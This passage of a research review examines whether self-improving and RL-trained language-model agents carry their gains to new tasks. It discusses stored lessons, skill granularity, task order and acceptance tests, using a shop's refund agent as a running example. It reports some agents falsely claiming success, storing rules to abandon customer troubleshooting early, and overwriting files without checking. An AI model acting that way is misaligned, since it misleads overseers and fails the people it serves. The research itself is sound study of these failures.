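The researchers also trained agents in all five environments, one after another or on a shuffled mixture. The two methods produced similar final scores, though agents trained on one environment after another forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA. This comparison doesn't test whether a mixture helps in new environments, because the training included all five.

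### Environments that do less damage

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which training environment a developer should choose when nobody knows where the agent will be used. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, a laboratory simulation called SciWorld, and a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban. The untrained model could do almost nothing in two of these, so they started from two partly trained versions. One had received a small amount of RL in WebShop, and the other had been trained to imitate example runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

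The table gives success rates for the second version, averaged over three training runs.

| Training environment | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

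With the second Llama version, every score outside the training environment fell. With the first, four of six fell. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most such scores rose. After training in ALFWorld, their 7B model gained 5.7 points in WebShop, while the two Llama versions lost 19.2 and 7.8.

One possible reason is that the Llama versions had only recently been trained on the shopping task. The version that lost 19.2 points had trained with RL in WebShop for just 20 steps, whereas the agents that Xi and colleagues had trained fully in WebShop lost at most 1.4 points there after further training elsewhere. The two studies also used different models and prompts. In Liu and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, the prompt lists the available actions at every step, the feature that Xi and colleagues blame for the damage from BabyAI. Neither study tested whether removing the list prevents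 the damage.

Imitating example runs helped the agent keep the skills those runs covered. Training in Sokoban cut the first version's WebShop success from 34.4 to 15.0 percent, but the second version, which had imitated the examples, fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. The examples did not include Sokoban, and training in WebShop cut the second version's Sokoban success from 14.1 to 9.0 percent, while the first version's stayed almost the same.

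To compare training environments, Liu and colleagues ranked the trained agents on each unseen environment and added up the ranks. Agents trained in SciWorld ranked best overall, followed by those trained in Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. The realism of the training environment did not seem to matter much, since training on Sokoban's abstract grid hurt performance in SciWorld's simulated laboratory less than training in ALFWorld's household did.

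The researchers point instead to two properties. The first is the richness of the state information, measured as the average number of characters the agent sees at each step, which is about 1,570 in ALFWorld and between 2,850 and 3,110 in the others. The second is planning complexity, measured as the average number of steps the starting model takes, with every failure counted as 50 steps. WebShop averages 33.9 steps and the others average 42 to 44. The two environments that did the least damage are high on both measures.

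Four environments are too few to establish such a rule. The second measure is also hard to interpret, because counting each failure as 50 steps makes it depend heavily on how often the starting model fails. It ranks the four environments in the same order as their starting failure rates. Training in environments where the model starts out performing badly might preserve other skills for some reason unrelated to planning.

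Liu and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that an agent loses more in other environments because it has learned more in its training environment. They trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain there was 68.4 points, more than the 60.6 from training in ALFWorld. The Sokoban agent still scored higher than the ALFWorld agent in WebShop, 36.9 percent to 30.5, and the two were almost equal in SciWorld.

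### Irrelevant text and explicit reasoning

Richness is easy to change, so the researchers tested it directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a page from WebShop, but kept the tasks, actions and rewards the same. An agent that responds to a fixed pattern in the text should do worse when other text surrounds it, so training should favour agents that look for the relevant facts.

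The added text raised scores in unseen environments in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.8 points. With the second version of the model, it raised success in ALFWorld after WebShop training from 17.0 to 25.8 percent. That was the only one of the 15 scores to end above the starting model's, so the added text mostly reduced the damage from training.

The method is easy to apply, and the shop could try it by putting unrelated notices into the order records its agent trains on. The results don't prove that richness itself matters, because the added text also varied from one attempt to the next. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would separate the effect of length from that of variety.

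Explicit reasoning, in which the agent writes out its thoughts before each action, seems to matter more. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training without it, 13 of 17 scores in unseen environments fell. With the second version, the agent trained in Sokoban scored 25 points higher in Sokoban without reasoning, but its success rate fell from 20.0 to 9.2 percent in ALFWorld and from 34.0 to 25.8 percent in WebShop. The most extreme case was the agent trained in ALFWorld, whose success rate in WebShop was 30.5 percent with reasoning and 1.0 percent without.

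Their explanation is that an agent that acts without reasoning first can succeed in its training environment by learning patterns that hold only there. But they removed reasoning from the tests as well as the training, and they don't report how the starting model scores without it. Some of the loss may therefore come from this model doing worse on any task when it can't reason first. Either way, a shop that saves money by training its agent to answer immediately should test it on other tasks besides refunds.

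### Models that learn from their own judgements

In all of these environments, a program checks whether the agent has succeeded. No such program exists for a customer's complaint, so the shop might be tempted to let the model judge its own answers.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, to test how far this can go. For example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent answer is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. Puzzles get harder as people are added, because n people allow 2ⁿ possible answers.

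The model writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each answer 16 times. If enough verdicts agree, the system labels the answer right or wrong; otherwise it discards the answer. Training then makes the answers judged right more likely relative to those judged wrong. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B only on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people (%) | 4–5 people (%) | 6–8 people (%) | All (%) |
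|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Three rounds on its own judgements | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| One round on the correct answers | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One round on its own judgements, then one on the correct answers | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |

The gain carried over to larger puzzles. It was 13.2 points at the practised size, 18.6 on puzzles with four or five people and 9.4 on those with six to eight. In slides on the study, Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues state that self-evolution does not improve out-of-distribution generalisation, but these numbers do not support so strong a claim. However, three rounds of self-judgement achieved less than one round with the correct answers. The 44.1 percent is also probably partly luck, because it is the best result from four settings for the final round, and the others reached 40.4 to 42.6 percent.

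The models improved much less when the test subject differed from the training subject. After training on their own judgements of mathematics and science problems, Gemma 3 4B rose from 31.0 to 33.2 percent on the logic puzzles, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.1 to 17.6 percent.

The researchers then gave the model 32 attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. Training had raised the single-attempt score from 31.0 to 44.1 percent, but it raised the 32-attempt score only from 78.0 to 78.8 percent.

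Suppose a model solves a puzzle in one attempt out of ten. Its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97 percent. If training raises its success rate to four in ten, the single-attempt score rises by 30 points and the 32-attempt score by only about 3. If training instead taught the model to solve a puzzle it could never solve before, the 32-attempt score would rise much more. In Qi and colleagues' results the 32-attempt score hardly moved, so they conclude that training mainly made the model more confident in answers it could already reach.

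Guessing complicates this conclusion. A puzzle with two people has only four possible answers, and one with five has 32. If the test has equal numbers of puzzles of each size, random guessing would solve about 7 percent of them with one guess and about 60 percent with 32. Some puzzles counted as already within the model's reach may therefore be ones it could only guess. Learning to solve those reliably would be a new ability that the 32-attempt score could not show. Results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems where guessing helps much less, support the researchers' view, but the gain is smaller. The single-attempt score rose from 75.8 to 78.3 percent, and the 32-attempt score rose from 93.8 to 94.0 percent.

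Qi and colleagues give no 32-attempt score for the model trained on correct answers, so it is also unclear whether self-judgement is the cause. Greater confidence is still useful to the shop, because its agent gets one attempt at each customer's message. It would help least with requests that the agent has never handled correctly.

The quality of the judgements limits what the model can learn from them. Gemma 3 4B at first accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones, little better than chance. The larger Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8 percent when it was also allowed to revise its answers after criticism, close to the 53.6 percent achieved by training on correct answers.

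### Agents that set their own tasks

An agent doesn't have to judge its own answers if it invents tasks that a program can check. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B explore a set of tools and then write a task with an example solution, three examples of failure and code to check the result. The system kept a task only if the solution passed the check and the failures didn't. In one retail environment, it kept 5.2 percent of the proposed tasks. The model then practised on those tasks and learned from its successful attempts.

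The agent's average success on existing test tasks in four environments rose from 12.0 to 23.5 percent. More than half of that improvement came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2 to 44.9 percent. In customer service, the tested area closest to the shop's work, success rose from 8.9 to 13.0 percent for a retailer and from 2.5 to 4.2 percent for an airline.

Zhou and colleagues read the agents' attempts and found that most of the improvement was specific to one environment. The agent had learned, for instance, the input format of a particular hotel-booking tool, and to ask for a customer's email address and postcode before opening an account. Training one model on tasks from all four environments gave an average of 23.0 percent, no better than training four separate models. If the agents had been learning general skills, practice in one environment should have helped in the others.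 But Zhou and colleagues did not test an agent in an environment left out of its training, so they did not measure transfer directly.

With four attempts per task, average success rose from 27.9 to 41.3 percent. Four attempts are too few to tell whether this is evidence against Qi and colleagues' conclusion. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10 to 20 percent per attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in four attempts rises from 34 to 59 percent, even though it could already solve the task sometimes.

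With only 200 invented tasks, extra attempts at each one raised the agent's score on those tasks but slightly lowered its test score. With 800 tasks, extra attempts raised both scores.

### Training in many environments

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured what kind of variety is worth most. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task, and fitted the formula

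L = K × D^(−α) + L∞,

where L is minus the logarithm of the success rate, D is the quantity they varied, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. A larger α means that adding more of that quantity helps more. For an 8B model using apps and household commands, α was 0.45 for environments, 0.27 for tasks and 0.13 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments would therefore remove about 27 percent of the removable loss, compared with 17 percent for tasks and 9 percent for attempts.

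The advantage came mainly from new worlds, such as an app or code repository with its own contents. Changing only the starting state of a familiar world helped very little. When there were few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect. If this holds for customer service, the shop's agent would learn more from practice with a second company's order system than from another thousand messages about the shop's own.

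*Agent-World* (2026) tested larger numbers of training environments. Average success on four outside tests, including airline customer service, rose from 18.4 percent with no training environments to 38.5 percent with 1,978, though the improvement slowed after about 500. The gain may partly reflect more training tasks, a possibility that He and colleagues reduced by keeping the amount of practice nearly constant as they added environments.

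Even after such varied training, agents improve less on tasks that differ substantially from those they practised. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a 35B model in generated environments and reports gains of 0.56 on new tasks from the practised families and 0.63 on unseen but similar families. The gains were 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of families that required different kinds of decisions or restricted how the agent could explore. Those gains give transfer ratios of about 0.4 and 0.3, far higher than the 0.08 for Xi and colleagues' agents, which trained in a single environment, though the scales and tasks differ.

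### From small models to frontier agents

None of these studies trained a frontier model's weights, and most used models with 1 to 14 billion weights that scored low before training. As with the models that had only been pretrained in Dobler and colleagues' experiments, much of the gain may have come from basic skills that a frontier model already has, such as issuing valid commands.

The effect of model size within the tested range depends on what the researchers measured. Xi and colleagues' 3B and 7B models gained almost the same amount in unseen environments. But Gemma's 12B version was much better at judging its own outputs than the 1B version, and larger models may be able to learn from their own verdicts on tasks where small ones can't. Frontier developers can also train in many more environments than most of these experiments used, so results from training in a single environment are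 a poor guide to how well their models will transfer.

Some evidence suggests that strong models still lose performance under a shift. In *SEAR* (2026), a robotics system that improves through practice, the frontier model Opus wrote the code that controls a robot. The code succeeded in 94.4 percent of simulated tests under the practised conditions, 66.0 percent with hardware faults and 47.7 percent after changes to the scene. But the model's weights stayed fixed, and all three scores were measured after practice. Without scores from before practice under the same faults and scene changes, we can't tell how much of the gain was lost.

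## Studies of what the agents learned, and why it stays tied to the original tasks

An agent's notes, skills and harness instructions are mostly plain text, so researchers can read the lessons stored there, which they cannot do with a model's weights. They can also delete the parts that are wrong, or store the same content in another form, and then test the agent again. These experiments give better evidence than scores alone about why gains do not carry over to new inputs.

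### Learning only from failures

The shop's agent learns when a supervisor overturns one of its refusals. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder setting, in which agents learn only from failed attempts and nobody tells them what went wrong.

The researchers used ten backbone models and three ways of storing experience. ReasoningBank writes notes, and Evo-Harness adds guidance to the harness. SkillOpt revises an instruction document and keeps a revision only if it raises the score on validation tasks. The agents worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop, customer service for a retailer, an airline and a phone company, and tasks on realistic websites in the WebArena benchmark.

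For each backbone, the researchers picked practice tasks that it had failed three times in a row. After each update, the agent retried the tasks that update was based on. It also periodically attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks with learning switched off.

The agents fixed some of their failures, but their held-out scores mostly stayed level or fell. On WebArena, 3.5 to 15.4 percent of retries succeeded, but most held-out scores did not rise. On the forum site, for example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 11.1 percent of its retries, but its held-out success fell from 55.6 to 48.1 percent, a drop of two tasks out of 27. A few agents improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, whose held-out WebShop score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 percent. Longer practice, on 800 household tasks, did not produce sustained gains.

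Even the repairs may be partly luck. An agent with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 66 percent chance of failing four times in a row, and it still has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on the next attempt without learning anything. The difficulty also shifted, because the researchers chose the practice tasks, but not the held-out tasks, for being hard.

### Four errors in the stored lessons

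Three annotators compared failed attempts with the lessons that agents drew from them, and found four kinds of error.

In *false success*, the agent credits an action that contributed to the failure. One agent had 30 steps to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent the first 20 searching all ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. It recommended in its notes searching every container of one type before starting on the next.

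*Misattribution* means missing the real cause or inventing one. An agent that had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page stopped at "Racks, Shelves & Drawers", in a different department, and reported success. It then stored the lesson that it should confirm its location from the labels on the page. It had already done that, but had mistakenly accepted a similar name.

In *distortion*, an agent stores a correct observation without the conditions under which it holds. In WebShop, for example, an agent on a results page must go back before starting a new search. One agent forgot to, received an error message and correctly worked out why. But it stored the rule that it must always go back from a results page, which would prevent it from opening any product.

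In *harmful guidance*, an agent stores a bad judgement as an instruction. After one failed phone-support conversation, an agent stored a rule to stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. It followed this rule in two later conversations, and both failed with possible repairs still untried. In one of them, the agent had caused the confusion by describing internal tools as if they were menu items on the customer's phone. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these conversations without the rule, so they don't claim that deleting it would have led to success.

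The table shows how often each error occurred in the updates that annotators reviewed. The first two columns are for customer service with Evo-Harness, and the last covers all 11 combinations of model, storage method and environment. One update can contain several errors.

| Error | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Range over all combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 27.9 | 31.7 | 19.7–43.8 |
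| Misattribution | 44.2 | 39.0 | 24.6–53.2 |
| Distortion | 34.9 | 19.5 | 19.5–35.1 |
| Harmful guidance | 32.6 | 26.8 | 23.0–43.2 |

These errors are common even with a strong model. But the annotators reviewed only lessons from failures, so it is unclear whether lessons from successes contain fewer of these errors.

### Keeping only the correct lessons

Wrong lessons do not appear to be the main obstacle to higher scores on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues checked the stored lessons by hand and kept only the correct ones in five configurations, two with Qwen3.5-27B and ReasoningBank and three with GPT-5.6 Sol and Evo-Harness. The agents then repaired slightly more of their own failures in all five, but in four the final held-out score was no higher than that of an agent with no stored experience.

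Wrong lessons therefore can't be the whole explanation. The test could still have missed a small benefit from the correct lessons, because the agents attempted each of the 134 held-out household tasks and 100 held-out customer-service tasks once. At a success rate near 50 percent, that gives a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Zhao and colleagues think the correct lessons were too closely tied to particular steps and conditions of the original tasks. They base this on reading the lessons and did not test it by rewriting them.

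The researchers tested whether agents using Qwen3.5-27B would learn more from better material. Some agents received the official grader's feedback after each failure, which in customer service could include the exact actions they should have taken. Others could return to the environment for ten more turns to investigate. Both changes raised held-out scores a little. Learning from successful attempts generally raised them more, and learning from a mixture of successes and failures usually produced scores in between.

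For the shop, this is a reason to let the agent learn from refunds it settled correctly as well as from overturned refusals. But the two groups of agents also practised on tasks of different difficulty. Those that learned from successes practised on tasks the backbone had solved in all three attempts, while those that learned from failures practised on tasks it had never solved. Agents may learn more that helps with ordinary held-out tasks by practising on easier ones, whether they succeed or fail. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same tasks would separate the two effects.

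### Lessons that agents ignore

A correct lesson is also useless if it doesn't affect what the agent does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' stored experience to see whether the agents behaved differently. Removing raw records of earlier attempts, or replacing them with irrelevant ones, substantially reduced success on most tasks. Altering condensed lessons usually made little difference.

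ReasoningBank provides the clearest test because it gives the agent only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless characters or unrelated advice hardly lowered success and sometimes raised it slightly. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the lessons' content, perhaps just the presence of text in that place. Larger models also ignored condensed lessons. The researchers attribute this to vague lessons, to models relying more on their immediate surroundings than on retrieved text, and to tasks that a model can solve with its existing knowledge.

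Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, found a similar case in simulated trading. After five practice episodes, SkillOpt scored 0.76 points above an agent that had learned nothing on similar new episodes, but 0.27 below it when the researchers changed how market information appeared or who else was trading. Hiding SkillOpt's learned skill during the test hardly changed its score. Another method, SkillBoost, gained 1.60 points on similar episodes and 0.54 in the changed episodes, and scored 1.24 points lower when its skill was hidden. All seven methods that gained on similar episodes gained less in the changed ones, and four scored below the agent that had learned nothing.

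Agents sometimes follow their lessons, as the phone-support agent did when it cited its rule before transferring a customer. Before concluding that a lesson caused poor results on new inputs, a developer can run the agent with that lesson scrambled to check whether its behavior changes.

### Chance and the order of tasks

Ye and colleagues at Salesforce tested the stability of two memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. They ran each method three times in each of 12 areas of web work, with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model. In 17 of the 24 combinations of method and area, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent without memory.

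The effects of chance can build up because an early result changes the agent's notes, which then affect later attempts. On map tasks, for example, the website sometimes failed to load a route, so the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a globe. This occasionally gave an acceptable answer, and the agent then saved the method to its notes. The earlier in a run it saved the method, the more often it used it later.

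However, a standard deviation calculated from three runs is imprecise, and the evidence that memory increases it was weaker with other backbones. ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what would be expected by chance.

Task order had a larger effect. The table shows average success on WebArena's 812 tasks. Order does not affect the agent without memory, because it treats every task separately.

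| Task order | No memory (%) | Agent Workflow Memory (%) | ReasoningBank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| First shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| Second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

In the default order, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With six runs instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points (p = 0.07). In the two shuffled orders, ReasoningBank lost about 4.5 points on average.

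The default order follows the tasks' numbers, and the early tasks tend to be easier. In two of the three success curves Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory started at around 75 percent and fell below 40 percent after task 150. The researchers suggest that the benchmark writers began with simple tasks. An agent that takes the tasks in this order writes its first notes on work it can already do, whereas the shop's customers won't send their easiest complaints first.

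This seems to fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents learn more from successes than from failures, since an agent succeeds more often on easy tasks. But a larger share of lessons from failures can't fully explain the loss, because Agent Workflow Memory stores only successful attempts, whatever the task order, and shuffling the tasks hurt it about as much on WebArena.

The effect of task order also varied by benchmark and model. On VisualWebArena, a related set of tasks involving images, ReasoningBank scored slightly higher in both shuffled orders than in the default one. In the first shuffled order on WebArena, it trailed the agent without memory by 3.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B, but by only 1.0 point with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

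### Missing information about the task

After reading the notes, Ye and colleagues suspected that the module that writes them often has too little information about the task or the environment. Besides recommendations for APIs that the agent could not use, the notes included advice to ask the user for confirmation, which the test environment doesn't allow. An agent that asked could wait for a reply until its time ran out.

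Sometimes the task itself was unclear. A user with a teeth-grinding problem asked the agent to "show me something" that could help. To pass, the agent had to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave medical advice instead. It then stored the lesson that it should first ask patients about their symptoms. In another case, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but the grader accepted only "0". The agent concluded that it should have looked for purchases in other accounts.

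To test this explanation, the researchers gave the module the grading rules and a record of which actions had failed, and told it to avoid APIs and requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8 to 52.7 percent in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, and stayed about the same in the default order. Missing information therefore caused some of the loss, but the agent still did worse in both shuffled orders than without memory.

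Ye and colleagues calculate that the added information recovered 31 percent of the loss. The figures above give about 44 percent if the loss is measured against the agent without memory. Either way, more than half of the loss remains unexplained. The shop would also find this treatment hard to copy in full, because the grading rules often contained the correct answer. The nearest equivalent in the shop is a supervisor's explanation of why a refusal was wrong.

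### Abstract lessons and raw records

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of a memory affects its use in new domains. Their agents worked on six programming benchmarks, ranging from short exercises to machine-learning research. On each benchmark, the agent could retrieve memories only from the other benchmarks. They stored the same past attempts in four forms, from most concrete to most abstract. The table gives average results with GPT-5-mini.

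| Form of memory | Success per attempt (%) | Solved at least once in three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| Raw record of commands and results | 43.8 | 53.4 |
| Workflow of the main commands | 44.9 | 53.8 |
| Summary of the attempt | 45.1 | 54.6 |
| General insight | 45.4 | 56.0 |

More abstract memories helped more by either measure, but the differences were small. Kim and colleagues emphasise the 3.7-point gain over three attempts. The gain per attempt, which was 1.9 points, is more relevant to a shop whose agent has one chance with each customer. The machine-learning benchmark also contributes 1.4 of the 3.7 points, and its scores move in steps of one twelfth, so that contribution comes from solving a single extra task.

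An insight could do better than a raw record simply because it is shorter. Kim and colleagues therefore compared insights with each other, using a language model to guess the original task from each one. On three benchmarks, the insights that revealed the least about the original task averaged 53.4 percent, compared with 52.3 percent for those that revealed the most. This supports their explanation, but a difference of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance.

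In GPT-5's classification of how the insights had helped, specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5 percent of the benefit. Most of it came from general working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and writing a quick test afterwards. Concrete memories sometimes did harm. One agent applied a way of writing files from an R project to a C++ project, and overwrote existing files without checking how they were organised. Insights could also mislead, as when an agent took advice to check for missing files before a long experiment as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training it had been asked to do.

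These results can seem to contradict the finding that agents rely on raw records and ignore condensed lessons. One possible reason for the difference is that the tests behind that finding used raw records from similar tasks, where copying earlier steps often works. Copying does more harm when the record comes from a different programming language.

A more general lesson isn't always better. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested agents' lessons on cases that looked like the original but called for a different action. Lessons often helped where they applied and did harm on these lookalikes, and broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones. "Check the delivery date before refusing a late return" should carry over to other products. "Be generous with late returns" covers more cases but would also lead the agent to grant refunds it should refuse.

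### Skills for whole tasks and for parts of tasks

How much of a task each skill covers may matter even more. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that stored one skill per task with agents that divided each task into subtasks and stored one skill for each. At the shop, a whole-task skill might cover how to settle a complaint about boots, while a subtask skill might cover how to find an order's delivery date, which is useful for many more messages.

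The study tested 11 models on office work, data analysis and everyday errands in AppWorld, and compared each agent's performance with and without stored skills.

| Skills stored for | Change with text skills (points) | Change with code skills (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Subtasks | +1.9 | +0.5 |

Code did worse than text in both cases. *Metis* (2026) also reports that text memory carries over to unseen tasks more reliably than code memory, and suggests that this is because an agent can reinterpret written advice as it works. In an extreme case from Feng and colleagues' tests, code skills that each covered a whole task cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on AppWorld from 27.3 to 1.0 percent. In 69 percent of those tasks, the agent stopped within two steps because it called a stored function for an entire earlier task and then assumed it had finished.

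The two kinds of agent also work differently, so Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent the skills that the subtask agent had stored. On the two models they tested, it scored 9.9 points higher on average than with its own skills. This is strong evidence that the skills themselves caused the difference in results. Compared with no skills, however, the borrowed skills clearly helped only on AppWorld, where success rose by 12.4 points. In office work and data analysis, they only brought the agent back to about the score it had without skills.

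About three quarters of the subtask text skills came from tasks that the agent had failed to solve. A failed attempt can include steps that worked, such as looking up the right order before applying the wrong deadline, and storing skills by subtask may preserve those steps. Shuffling the tasks made little difference to the gain on four models, where subtask text skills added 3.8 points in the original order and 3.6 after the shuffle.

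The researchers also looked for a way to predict which skills would be useful before an agent tries them. They used a program that turns texts into vectors to measure the similarity c between a skill and each of N tasks, and defined

utility = specificity × abstractness.

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two random tasks are to each other. Abstractness is exp(H)/N, where H is the entropy of the skill's similarities to the N tasks, converted to shares that add up to 1. It equals 1 if the skill is equally relevant to every task, and 1/N if it is relevant to only one. At the shop, "be helpful" would score low on specificity, and a note about one customer's boots would score low on abstractness. A skill for finding delivery dates should score reasonably well on both.

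Agents succeeded more often on tasks for which they retrieved higher-utility skills. To test whether this was cause and effect, Feng and colleagues split each skill library at its median utility and let the agent use one half at a time. The high-utility half did better in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. But on every benchmark, even the low-utility half of the subtask library did better than the high-utility half of the whole-task library, so the utility score misses much of what makes subtask skills useful. The score also can't detect errors, so a wrong rule such as "Always go back from a results page" would score about as well as the correct one.

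### Demonstrated causes and likely ones

The form in which an agent stores its experience is the best-supported cause of poor transfer, because Feng and colleagues changed the skills while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. They made this swap with only two models, and all their tasks were in English. A skill for finding delivery dates would probably help with Spanish messages too, but they did not test that.

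Missing information partly explains why what agents learn stays tied to the original tasks, but this has been shown for only one method on one benchmark. Wrong lessons can mislead an agent, but deleting them did not reliably improve performance on new tasks. Noise could account for ReasoningBank's small gain in the default order, but it is a poor explanation for the WebArena losses in shuffled order, which were 4 to 6 points with both methods and both shuffles.

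Correct lessons may fail because they are too narrow, but this is still a hypothesis. The results on subtask skills and abstract insights make it plausible, but the lessons in those experiments differed in more than their breadth. To test it directly, researchers could take the lessons that Zhao and colleagues verified, rewrite each one at several levels of generality, and try every version on the same held-out tasks. Including scrambled versions would show whether the agents were using the lessons at all.

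## Trials of remedies

No self-improvement loop reliably writes lessons that are both correct and broad, so many developers filter the lessons. The simplest filter is an acceptance test on tasks the agent did not practise on.

### Keeping only changes that pass a test

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, built RSEA, an agent that improves only through text added to its prompt. The text contains a general strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. In each round, the agent attempts some practice tasks, and its backbone model rewrites all of the text based on the results. RSEA then scores the new text on separate validation tasks. If the new text does at least as well as the current text, the next round starts from it. RSEA saves a text for later use only if it scores higher than all earlier texts and the agent with no added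 text. If no text does, RSEA keeps the original agent.

The table compares RSEA with the original agent and with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites its notes as it works and has no acceptance test.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original agent | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks (% success) | 134, five runs | 64.6 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| GAIA, research questions (% correct) | 30 | 16.7 | 13.3 | not reported |
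| τ-bench, retail customer service (% success) | 60 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| WebShop, online shopping (score from 0 to 1) | 100 | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.136 |

RSEA's gain on ALFWorld is statistically significant (p = 0.015), and its losses on GAIA and τ-bench are one task each. On WebShop, every rewritten text failed the validation test, so RSEA kept the original agent and the 0.008 difference is noise.

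The collapse of Dynamic Cheatsheet on WebShop suggests that the acceptance test may have prevented a similar collapse in RSEA. But the two methods also write different texts, and the researchers removed RSEA's test only on ALFWorld. There, RSEA without the test solved all the tasks used for selection and 66.7 percent of the final test tasks. With the test, it solved 67.3 percent of the final tasks, only 0.6 points more, while the original agent solved 63.6 percent.

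The method also accepted some gains that were due to luck. On τ-bench, the best validation score rose from 20 to 36 percent over the rounds, but the final test score did not rise. This looks like the selection effect that Hu and Tang measured. The method uses fairly little compute. The τ-bench run took 190 calls for rewriting and selection, and the saved text adds at most a few hundred tokens to each prompt.

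On each benchmark, the practice, validation and test tasks were of the same kind, so these results are not evidence about distributional shift. Even without a shift, the average hid a loss on ALFWorld, where success at cleaning objects fell from 80.0 to 73.5 percent while success at examining objects under a lamp rose from 6.7 to 26.7 percent.

If all the shop's validation messages are in English, such a test can't catch a loss in Spanish, and adding more English messages only makes the shop more confident in the wrong decision. Even if a tenth of the messages were in Spanish, the earlier update that gains 10 points in English and loses 5 in Spanish would pass. The test can catch the loss only if the set includes Spanish messages and the shop scores them separately.

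### A limit for every language

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, study acceptance rules with a separate limit for each category of task. The shop could treat each language as a category. An update then has to pass two checks:

average score of the new version − average score of the current version ≥ τ,

score of the new version in each language ≥ a − η.

Here τ is the smallest average gain worth accepting, η is the largest loss the shop will tolerate in any one language, and a is the earlier score in that language, which the shop compares with the new one.

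The choice of a determines how much loss can build up over repeated updates. If a is the current version's score and η is 2 points, ten successive updates can each lower the Spanish score by 2 points and still pass, for a total loss of 20 points. If a is the original agent's score, the total loss can't exceed η + 2ε, however many updates the shop accepts, where ε is the largest error in measuring any score. Setting a to the best score so far also protects gains that Spanish-speaking customers have already received.

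Hamm and Zhang tested a limit on losses in each category, using a language model that edited prompts for reasoning tasks. Without the limit, some category suffered a clear loss in 13 of 30 runs while the average score rose. With a limit tied to the original or best score, none of 30 runs had such a loss. The losses appeared only in intermediate versions of the prompt, so a developer who tested just the final version would not have known that customers had received worse service in the meantime. With stricter limits, the loop accepts fewer updates.

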